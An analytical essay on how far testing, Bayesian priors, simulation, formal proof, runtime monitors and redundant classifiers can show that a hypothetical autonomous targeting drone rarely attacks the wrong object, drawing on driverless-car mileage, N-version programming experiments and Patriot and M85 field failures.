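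*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors do not need to assume that tests are independent if they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a stated prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. They still have to express any doubt about independence as part of that prior belief.

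### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago, at far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of 1 in a billion on a 10-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program's response to a given input is either right or wrong, but inputs from the outside world arrive in an unpredictable order, so failures occur at random and testers can treat them like the failures of a machine.

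A program that just met this limit would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. To see a single failure, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. A good estimate would require more than one failure, and therefore even more testing.

Testing can still take too long when engineers fix each bug as they find it and use a "reliability growth model" to project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would reach the required rate after removing 23 bugs, but the remaining bugs would become so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

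Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the system's total running time was 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Common faults cause failures early, so engineers remove them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

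Littlewood and Strigini also put the main result more intuitively. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a system run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours. After 299 clean missions, then, the drone has about a 50% chance of flying the next 299 without a wrong attack. For a 95% chance of 1,000 clean missions, the observer would need to have already seen about 19,000. That is about a third of the 58,400 in the earlier calculation, because this method averages over all the failure rates the drone might have, while a confidence bound is based on the highest rate still compatible with the results. They expected the two approaches to agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

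Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. In one published example, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The assessor would essentially have to believe before the test that the system meets the million-hour target. Whether design reviews, proofs or simulation could justify that belief is a separate question.

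Neither paper shows that testing is useless for the example drone. One bad mission in 100, at two hours a mission, is about 5 failures in 1,000 hours, and Butler and Finelli class anything above 1 in 1,000 hours as "low reliability". Their result rules out testing for limits like those on nuclear weapons, so engineers must either accept a rate that testing can reach or stop claiming to have measured the lower one. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, took a middle position. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where they can, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

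Regulators and standards bodies have treated claims of very low software failure rates differently. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which is also the drone's required rate per encounter. The guidance for airliner software at the time set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no method of estimating them could be trusted. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

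### What driverless cars add

Driverless cars are a closer comparison than flight computers, because they too rely on learned software to classify what their sensors detect. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the formula for failure-free trials, with each mile counted as a trial, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show a rate that low. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

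That is the most favourable case. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, so the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, or 215 billion if they are only 5% safer. More common events need far less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one are enough to show that the cars' rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

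The same formula gives the number of encounters needed to show that the example drone makes fewer wrongful attacks than human crews. If crews wrongly attack 2% of other objects and the drone 1.6%, testers need about 6,200 independent encounters for an 80% chance of showing the difference. If crews wrongly attack only 1 in 100,000 and the drone's rate is again 20% lower, testers need about 12 million. Both figures assume the crews' error rate is known exactly, which it rarely is.

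Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in American cities, has driven nearly the distance that RAND calculated. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at their reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million in early July. That is enough driving to show that the cars do better than human drivers on common harms, such as injury crashes. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the company's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In an independent study of 50 million of the earlier miles, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

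For deaths the record is still too short. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report from Arizona, describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. It is hard to blame the Waymo car for that, but the company's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and so does the human figure. Even if this had been the only death in all 271.3 million miles, the 95% bound would be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. Any earlier death would push the bound higher still. Bringing it down to 1.09 would take at least 435 million miles in all, with no further death. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* likewise reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.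 (The comparison is loose in any case, since the RAND figure covers all American roads and Waymo's data cover city streets.)

The RAND calculation, which critics have called artificial, addresses how to justify allowing mass use of self-driving cars in the first place. On a system safety mailing list, the software engineer Derek Jones asked why it assumed only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was describing cars already in mass use. The difference matters even more for a weapon. An army could collect 29,956 missions quickly by sending the drone to war, but every failure would be an attack on a real person or someone's property, and the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

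### What a software update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that p stays the same across all trials. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the RAND model applies only to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Strigini concedes that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because if all the evidence is too little to support a claim, part of it is certainly too little as well.

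A software update breaks the assumption. After 299 clean missions, engineers might retrain the drone's neural network to recognise a new type of tank. The 299 missions are evidence only about the old network, and the new one may give a higher score to combine harvesters that the old one ignored. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the possible loss of reliability from a bad fix is "unbounded", however good the earlier record. They thought full confidence could return only after the new version had run for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

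If every update invalidates all earlier test results, a drone that is updated often may always be in use before its testing is complete. At ten missions a day, it takes a month to show that fewer than one mission in 100 goes badly, so with monthly updates each version would finish its test just as the next one replaced it. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take ten months per version.

Manufacturers can reasonably reply that most of the old evidence should still apply after a small change. Sometimes all of the evidence about wrong attacks does. If engineers only raise the threshold for attacking, the new version will attack nothing that the old one would have left alone, so a clean record on wrong attacks stays valid in the same conditions. The record on missed tanks does not, because the drone will now miss more of them. The evidence about classification also stays valid after a change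 to the radio, if the radio runs on separate hardware and cannot affect the classifier. In both cases the engineers can explain exactly why the change can't cause a new wrong attack.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers can build trust through small steps when the parts of a system interact in simple, well-understood ways. Engineers usually can't say this about a retrained network. Littlewood and Strigini also cited evidence that in some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The number of lines or parameters changed is a poor guide to how much the system's behaviour changed.

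A past run of harmless updates is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. The two authors give a formula for judging a development method by its record. With no prior opinion, if all n attempts so far have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If ten earlier updates all turned out well, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, which leaves a risk of about 8% that it made the drone worse. That is far too high for anyone who needs to be sure that no more than one mission in 10,000 goes badly.

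Engineers can also replay recordings from the earlier missions through the new version to quickly find any tractor that the old software ignored but the new version would attack. This test is weaker evidence if they trained or adjusted the new version on the same recordings, because the new version will then do well on those scenes whether or not it does well on others.

Recent statistical work tries to give old evidence partial weight instead of keeping or discarding all of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that moves to a new but related environment. It gives the earlier record less weight and combines it with new results and partial prior knowledge. If each of the drone's 299 old missions counted as half a mission, for example, testers would need about 150 new ones. The method is "conservative" because the assessor states only a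 few beliefs about the failure rate, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for changes to the car itself, including some that assume the change was an improvement.

A simple version of this reasoning shows how much depends on the starting belief. Before testing the updated drone, engineers state how sure they are that it makes wrong attacks on no more than 1 mission in 1,000. They want to end up 95% sure that the rate is no more than 1 in 100. In the least favourable case, the number of new clean missions they need is as follows:

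| Initial confidence in 1 in 1,000 | New clean missions needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 50% | 326 |

If the engineers are 90% confident in the new version before flying it, they save almost three-quarters of the original 299 missions, but at 50% they save none. Claiming that most of the evidence carries over therefore means claiming about 90% confidence in advance, and an examiner should ask what supports that figure. Strigini reaches a similar view of his own group's later work on changes to a car or its use. He finds that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

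### Why no test shows a rate of zero

For any number of clean trials, there is a failure rate above zero that would probably have produced the same result. A drone that makes a wrong attack on 1 mission in 2,990 has a 90% chance of flying 299 clean missions, so the test can barely distinguish it from a perfect one. Ten times as many missions would probably include a wrong attack by that drone, but probably not by one that fails once in 29,900. The upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n after n clean trials, shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

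A Bayesian assessor can assign a probability to perfection, and some of the conservative methods support claims that software is free of faults. Suppose the assessor begins with a 50% belief that the drone never makes a wrong attack. If the only alternative is a rate of 1 wrong attack per 100 missions, then 299 missions without a wrong attack raise that belief to about 95%. If the alternative is 1 per 10,000, the same missions raise it to less than 51%. More trials would raise it further but never to 100%, unless the assessor was certain from the start. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that assessors can rarely collect enough evidence to eliminate doubt about a claimed failure rate.

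The bound also applies only to the conditions in which testers ran their trials. If they flew all 299 missions over farmland in summer, the limit of 1 in 100 does not apply to the same drone over a town in the snow.

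## Simulation, formal proof and redundancy in place of more trials

A month of test flights can show that the example drone makes a wrong attack on no more than 1 mission in 100, but showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take more than eight years. Engineers can try to make up for the missing flights by flying the drone in a simulator, proving facts about its software, adding components that block or double-check its attacks, or counting what they learned while building it as evidence. All of these methods replace test flights with assumptions, and the resulting claims about the drone are only as reliable as those assumptions.

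### Simulated encounters

A simulator generates a scene, computes what the drone's camera would register, and passes the result to the drone's real control software, which scores each object as it would in flight. With enough computers, engineers can run millions of encounters a day. They also know which attacks were wrong, because they placed every object in the scene. With real recordings, somebody has to label the objects by hand. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that directly proving a driverless car's perception reliable would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames, and that the labelling would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

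When failures are rare, engineers learn little from most simulated encounters, so they steer the simulator towards the difficult ones. Suppose an improved version of the drone wrongly attacks only tracked farm vehicles that are half hidden by trees. It attacks 5% of those it sees, and they make up 1 in 1,000 of its encounters. Its true rate of wrong attacks is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 encounters. A run of 10,000 ordinary simulated encounters would probably contain no wrong attacks.

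The engineers could instead use importance sampling. They would put half-hidden farm vehicles in 5,000 of the 10,000 encounters, which is 500 times their real share, and the drone would make about 250 wrong attacks. Counting each as 1/500 of an attack gives 0.5 in 10,000, which is again 1 in 20,000, but this estimate comes from about 250 failures instead of one or none.

The reweighting depends on knowing how common these vehicles are. If they make up 1 in 200 encounters where the drone will fly, its true rate is 1 in 4,000, and it misses its requirement of 1 in 10,000. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) consider this a fundamental problem in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon. They argue that an autonomous system can face so many combinations of inputs, memory contents and missions that nobody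 could test even a representative sample. Testers are also unlikely to know how often each combination occurs, even without an enemy trying to create unusual ones.

They consider searching for failures more promising than estimating a failure rate. One approach concentrates the tests where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. If turning a tractor by a few degrees raises its score from 0.3 to 0.8, engineers should look closely at tractors from that angle. The search may find flaws to fix, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how often such scenes occur.

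Engineers also need to know why a failure happened. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and they want instruments that record each stage. Their example is the fatal collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in 2018, which investigators were then still examining. The software might have taken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, misjudged her position, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The designers might also have left emergency braking to the safety driver because the software raised too many false alarms. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and engineers could not tell which was correct from a record of the collision alone.

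### How simulator errors limit the claim

Call the rate of wrong attacks in simulation *s*. Call *d* the share of real encounters in which the drone would make a wrong attack but would ignore the same object in the simulator, perhaps because simulated mud doesn't hold heat as real mud does. The real rate can then be as high as

*s* + *d*.

More simulated encounters improve the estimate of *s* but not of *d*. To estimate *d*, engineers have to fly real encounters, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the results. If they find no such disagreement in 1,000 independent encounters, *d* could still be as high as about 1 in 330, by the same formula as for failure-free trials. They then can't claim a rate below that, even after a billion simulated encounters. Lowering the bound on *d* to 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 matched encounters, as many as testing the drone directly would take.

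Engineers can learn more from each live encounter by comparing the live and simulated scores instead of the decisions. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than 0.05, and the simulated scores of tractors stay at least 0.3 below the threshold for attack. Attacking a tractor would then require an error at least six times as large as any the engineers have seen. This is good evidence, but a rare scene could still produce a much larger error than the scenes they compared.

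They can also stage the difficult cases on a real test range. If half-hidden farm vehicles really make up 1 in 1,000 encounters and the drone attacks fewer than 1 in 20 of them, they add less than 1 in 20,000 to the overall rate of mistaken attacks. Testers would need only 59 live encounters with no attack to show that the drone meets the 1 in 20 limit. But the other 999 in 1,000 encounters may include an object that nobody thought to stage.

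How realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose. Sparrow and colleagues accept a crude model of the weather for exploring how software makes decisions, as long as the simulated sensor data are in exactly the right format. A crude model is much less suitable for estimating a failure rate, because the estimate's accuracy depends on whether the classifier misclassifies simulated images as often as real ones.

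### What engineers can and cannot prove

In formal verification, engineers write a property in mathematical notation and prove that the software satisfies it for every possible input. They could prove, for example, that the drone never releases a weapon outside its permitted area if its position data is correct.

The relevant part of the program can be very short. It sends the release signal only if the classifier requests an attack and the drone's position is inside the boundary. If the position is outside, the program sends no signal, whatever the classifier requests. The proof therefore holds even if nobody understands how the neural network computes its scores, and it covers every position outside the boundary, while trials could check only some of them.

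Most of the remaining risk comes from the condition "given correct position data". If the navigation system reports a false position on 1 mission in 1,000, the proof offers no protection on that mission. The proof also assumes that the operator entered the right boundary and that the processor runs the program as written. The property it establishes concerns where the drone releases the weapon, not where the weapon lands. If the weapon can travel 300 metres after release and the position can be wrong by 20 metres, the release boundary must lie at least 320 metres inside the permitted area.

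Proving that a weapon "attacks only combatants" is much harder, because someone would first have to define "combatant" in terms of the data the software receives. The same pixels could show a fighter or a farmer with a hunting rifle. A soldier who has surrendered is no longer a lawful target but may look much the same as before. The difference lies in the person's role, intentions and earlier conduct, which the image may not show. A rule based on pixels must treat identical images the same way, even when they require different answers, so the property has no complete specification. Better sensors would reduce ambiguous cases but would not provide a definition.

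The requirement "attacks only armoured vehicles" is easier to specify, since a vehicle's type is usually visible. Even so, nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that an armoured vehicle might produce, so engineers train a network on examples instead. They can prove narrower facts about the network, such as that no small change in brightness would alter its decision on one image, but they can infer little from that about its decisions on other images.

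*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines reliable software as software that makes good decisions in all situations, but leaves what counts as a good decision outside its scope. It also reports that engineers could not yet turn written safety standards into formal specifications for checking tools. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from workshops chaired by Ufuk Topcu, likewise calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck. More powerful proof software would not remove this bottleneck, because it would still need a clear requirement to prove.

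### Monitors that block an attack

A runtime monitor, such as the boundary check, is a separate component that tracks the drone's behaviour during the mission and can stop an attack. If it is simple enough, engineers can verify it completely, even though they can't verify the network it supervises. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends monitors as an extra layer of defence, partly because learned sensors are often not good enough on their own.

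A monitor can also limit the damage from errors it does not detect. If it allows only one attack per mission and the drone meets its 100 objects in random order, the share of missions with a wrong attack falls from 62% to about 15%, whatever the cause of the errors. But the average number of correct attacks also falls, from 4.75 to about 0.85. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor that raises a warning on every input, which makes the network safe but useless.

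Simple limits do not catch the drone's most common mistake, mistaking a tractor for a tank, because the tractor may be inside the permitted area, within the time window and moving at a plausible speed. To stop that attack, the monitor would have to identify the object. Without a written specification of a tank, it would have to learn from examples, and it could be wrong for the same reasons as the classifier.

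To reduce wrong attacks from 1 in 100 encounters to 1 in 10,000, the monitor would have to block 99% of them. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to see it block 299 wrong attacks in a row. Since the drone attempts one wrong attack per 100 encounters with other objects, they would need about 29,900 encounters to collect 299, almost as many as for a direct test. They could collect them faster in a simulator, but then they would have to show that simulated mistakes resemble real ones.

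Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof, as *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes. For example, the drone could compare its satellite position with an estimate from its motion sensors and hold fire if the two disagree. This reduces the danger of a false position but does not eliminate it, because both could be wrong.

The monitor can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, stale information and wrong thresholds among the causes, and recommends setting a deadline for each response. A warning that arrives after the weapon has left the drone is usually too late. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a limit, not the probability of failure. An examiner still has to work out how much a monitor lowers the failure rate.

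### Two classifiers instead of one

Another option is to install a second classifier and attack only if both identify the object as an armoured vehicle. If each wrongly accepts 1 in 100 other objects, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on

1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000.

That is exactly the required rate. Testing would also take fewer encounters, because testers could check each classifier separately against the looser limit of 1 in 100. Under Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, this would take about 370 clean encounters per classifier, or 740 in all instead of 29,956. But the drone would miss more tanks, since two independent classifiers that each recognise 95% of tanks would both recognise only about 90%.

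The case for redundancy depends on the errors being independent. Engineers had long hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson published a direct test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

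Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 cases. They failed together on 1,255, including two cases on which eight versions failed.

The programmers had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to an unclear specification.

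Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. The experiment used only one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. They concluded that redundant software may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

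Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Taking the majority answer from groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

This is weaker evidence for redundancy than it looks, because more than half of the original average came from a single very bad program, whose unusual errors the other two programs in a group could outvote. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, because many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, which voting could not remove. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems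 in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting achieved less than half of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

Image classifiers also share errors, which matters more for the drone. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with separate data, designs and starting values, and still found a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same images. They could train the networks to have uncorrelated errors, but each network then became less accurate. Their experiments used simple images such as handwritten characters, so the figure for a military camera could be quite different. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that the errors of standard image classifiers overlap even more than those of human observers.

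If each of the drone's classifiers is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1 in 100, a very small correlation is enough to spoil the calculation:

| Correlation between errors | Both classifiers wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 920 |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 170 |
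| 1 | 1 in 100 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second classifier prevents about 40% of the wrong attacks, which is worth having but short of the required 99%.

Engineers can lower the correlation between classifiers' errors by making the classifiers more different. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), changing the training data reduced shared errors more than changing the network's design. Gottschalk and colleagues also reduced them by giving each network a different view of the same object, but the networks together still performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A buyer should therefore prefer a second classifier with its own sensor and training data over another network trained on the same pictures.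 Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways, possibly across a whole force at once, so a second drone running the same software would add very little.

Showing that the correlation is low enough again takes tens of thousands of encounters, because distinguishing a correlation of 0 from one of 0.01 means distinguishing a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 5,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates required of flight software, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it for granted.

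### Giving credit for earlier evidence

By the time trials begin, engineers may have simulation results, formal proofs, design reviews and the records of similar systems. A Bayesian assessor can use all of this evidence to form a prior belief about the failure rate. The assessor can then state that belief in the safety case, the structured argument for approving the weapon, where others can examine it.

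One convenient form of prior treats the earlier evidence as if it were *m* clean encounters that the drone has already completed. After *n* more clean encounters, the assessor's confidence that the drone makes no more than 1 wrong attack in 10,000 is

1 − 0.9999^(*m* + *n*).

To be 95% confident, the assessor needs *m* + *n* to reach 29,956, the same total as in the test without prior evidence. Each encounter's worth of credit therefore saves one real encounter. Three assessors who give different amounts of credit can look at the same 1,000 trials and reach very different conclusions:

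| Credit for earlier evidence | Confidence before the trials | After 1,000 clean encounters | After 1,000 encounters with one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 encounter | about 0% | 10% | under 1% |
| 10,000 encounters | 63% | 67% | 30% |
| 29,000 encounters | 94.5% | 95.0% | 80% |

The third assessor reaches the 95% target, but the trials contributed only half a percentage point of that. If the drone makes one wrong attack, its observed rate is ten times the permitted one, yet this assessor is still 80% confident that it meets the requirement. The calculation is correct in every row, so an examiner needs to ask how the assessor arrived at the credit and whether the same evidence was counted more than once.

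The Pentagon already accepts arguments of this kind for explosives. Sparrow and colleagues note that it fields weapons after analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, although nobody could run enough tests to confirm such figures. They regard this as a precedent for autonomous systems. But engineers know a great deal about what makes an explosive detonate, while for many autonomous systems Sparrow and colleagues found no theory that predicts which tasks will be easy and which will be hard. An assessor would have little basis for crediting the drone's classifier with 29,000 encounters.

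## Why failure rates in the field exceed those in tests

Suppose that tests of the example drone cover 99% of the encounters it will have in the field. In those conditions it wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 of the objects that are not armoured vehicles. The other 1% of encounters involve something the testers left out, such as deep snow or a foreign make of harvester, and there the drone wrongly attacks one object in ten. Its overall rate of wrong attacks is

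0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1.1 in 1,000 encounters, eleven times the rate in the tests. If the encounters are independent, about one mission in ten now includes a wrong attack, instead of the one in 100 that the commanders accepted.

The untested 1% of encounters accounts for 91% of the wrong attacks. If engineers eliminated every wrong attack in the tested conditions, the overall rate would fall only from 1.1 to 1 in 1,000. Reducing the untested share, or the failure rate within it, does far more:

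| Share of encounters outside the tests | Wrong attacks in those encounters | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10 | 51 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 11 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10,000 |

An examiner can rarely fill in the first two columns for a real weapon, because doing so requires knowing which conditions the testers left out and how the weapon would have behaved in them.

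Tests tend to leave out conditions that are expensive or dangerous to reproduce, or hard to foresee. Engineers also fix the failures that testing reveals, so the faults that remain mostly appear in conditions that nobody tested. Field rates are not always higher, however, because testers who deliberately stage difficult encounters may see a higher failure rate than soldiers do.

### A submunition on soft ground

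The M85, an Israeli-designed submunition, is a useful case because its unexploded bomblets stay on the ground and can be counted. One artillery shell scatters 49 of them. The claimed failure rate was about 1%, which would have met the limit the Pentagon set for its own submunitions in 2008. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, King, Dullum and Østern examined strike sites there for the charity Norwegian People's Aid and estimated a failure rate of roughly 10% (*M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, 2007). At that rate, 100 shells leave about 490 unexploded bomblets, rather than the 49 expected at 1%.

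The estimate is rough, since nobody recorded how many bomblets had fallen at each site, but counting errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The difference in ground is a better explanation. Armies usually test a production batch by firing shells onto flat, hard, open land, where a bomblet that lands nose-first hits hard enough to trigger its fuze. In southern Lebanon, many bomblets fell on slopes, into soft soil or through vegetation.

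The M85 also has a self-destruct mechanism, which should destroy any bomblet that fails to explode on impact. This was the main reason to expect so few failures. But the mechanism starts only once the fuze has armed, which happens in flight as a trailing ribbon unscrews the firing pin. If the fuze never arms, neither the impact nor the self-destruct mechanism will set off the bomblet.

Suppose that 9% of bomblets never arm, and another 10% arm but don't explode on impact. A back-up that destroys nine in ten of the second group reduces their share to 1%, but the 9% that never armed remain, so the total is still 10%. An engineer who assumed the failures were independent would have multiplied the initial failure rate of 19% by the back-up's failure rate of 10% and expected about 2%. One cause could likewise defeat both of the example drone's classifiers.

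### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the area failed to fire at it. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

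When a Patriot radar detects an object, the software predicts where a missile would appear next and searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If it finds nothing there, it discards the first detection as a false alarm. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 1/10, a number with no exact binary form. The computer kept 24 binary digits and dropped the rest, which introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error was

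3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

According to the General Accounting Office, this shifted the range gate by 687 metres, so the software looked for the Scud in the wrong place.

Patriot's designers expected crews to use it against aircraft and move it after a few hours. The fault shifted the range gate further the longer the computer ran, but after eight hours the shift was only 55 metres, which was almost harmless. After about 20 hours it was large enough to lose a Scud, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Even thousands of short tests would not have revealed the failure. Reliability calculations based on failure-free trials assume the same failure rate in every trial, but here the rate depended on the time since the computer's last restart.

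Israeli users told the Army on 11 February that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of running. The Army corrected the software within days and warned crews about "very long" running times, but did not say how long that was. The corrected version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer every few hours, which took a minute or so, would have kept the error small in the meantime.

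Combat use can correct a weapon's test results only if someone records what the weapon hit. After the 1991 Gulf War, nobody could say how often the Patriot had worked. The Army claimed success in more than 70% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40% in Israel. In a second report in 1992, the General Accounting Office found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Many of the others may have succeeded, but the Army had not collected the data to show it.

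### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite error and fired at friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, identified several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for that class were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile worldwide, when narrower ones would have suited the threat from Iraq. The Tornado also did not answer the coded radio query used to identify friendly aircraft, known as identification friend or foe, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had trained mainly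 on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. They also had limited information about other air traffic because their battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment.

A designer might have counted on these safeguards to back each other up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software misclassifies 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft and the radio query fails for 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, both occur for 1 in 100,000 aircraft. If the query instead fails for 1 in 10, as it might with poorly maintained equipment, the combined rate rises to 1 in 10,000, even though the software is no worse. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reported in 2005 that identification equipment had performed poorly in the war and in many earlier training exercises. The exercises had already exposed the weakness, but the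 armed forces had not fixed it.

The task force also compared the number of missiles with the number of aircraft. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two aircraft wrongly shot down in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. (The rate would be higher among aircraft that flew within range of a Patriot.) But two of the 11 objects in this count that the Patriots attacked were friendly aircraft, or nearly one in five. The system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, but over Iraq, real missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft.

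### A change of camera angle

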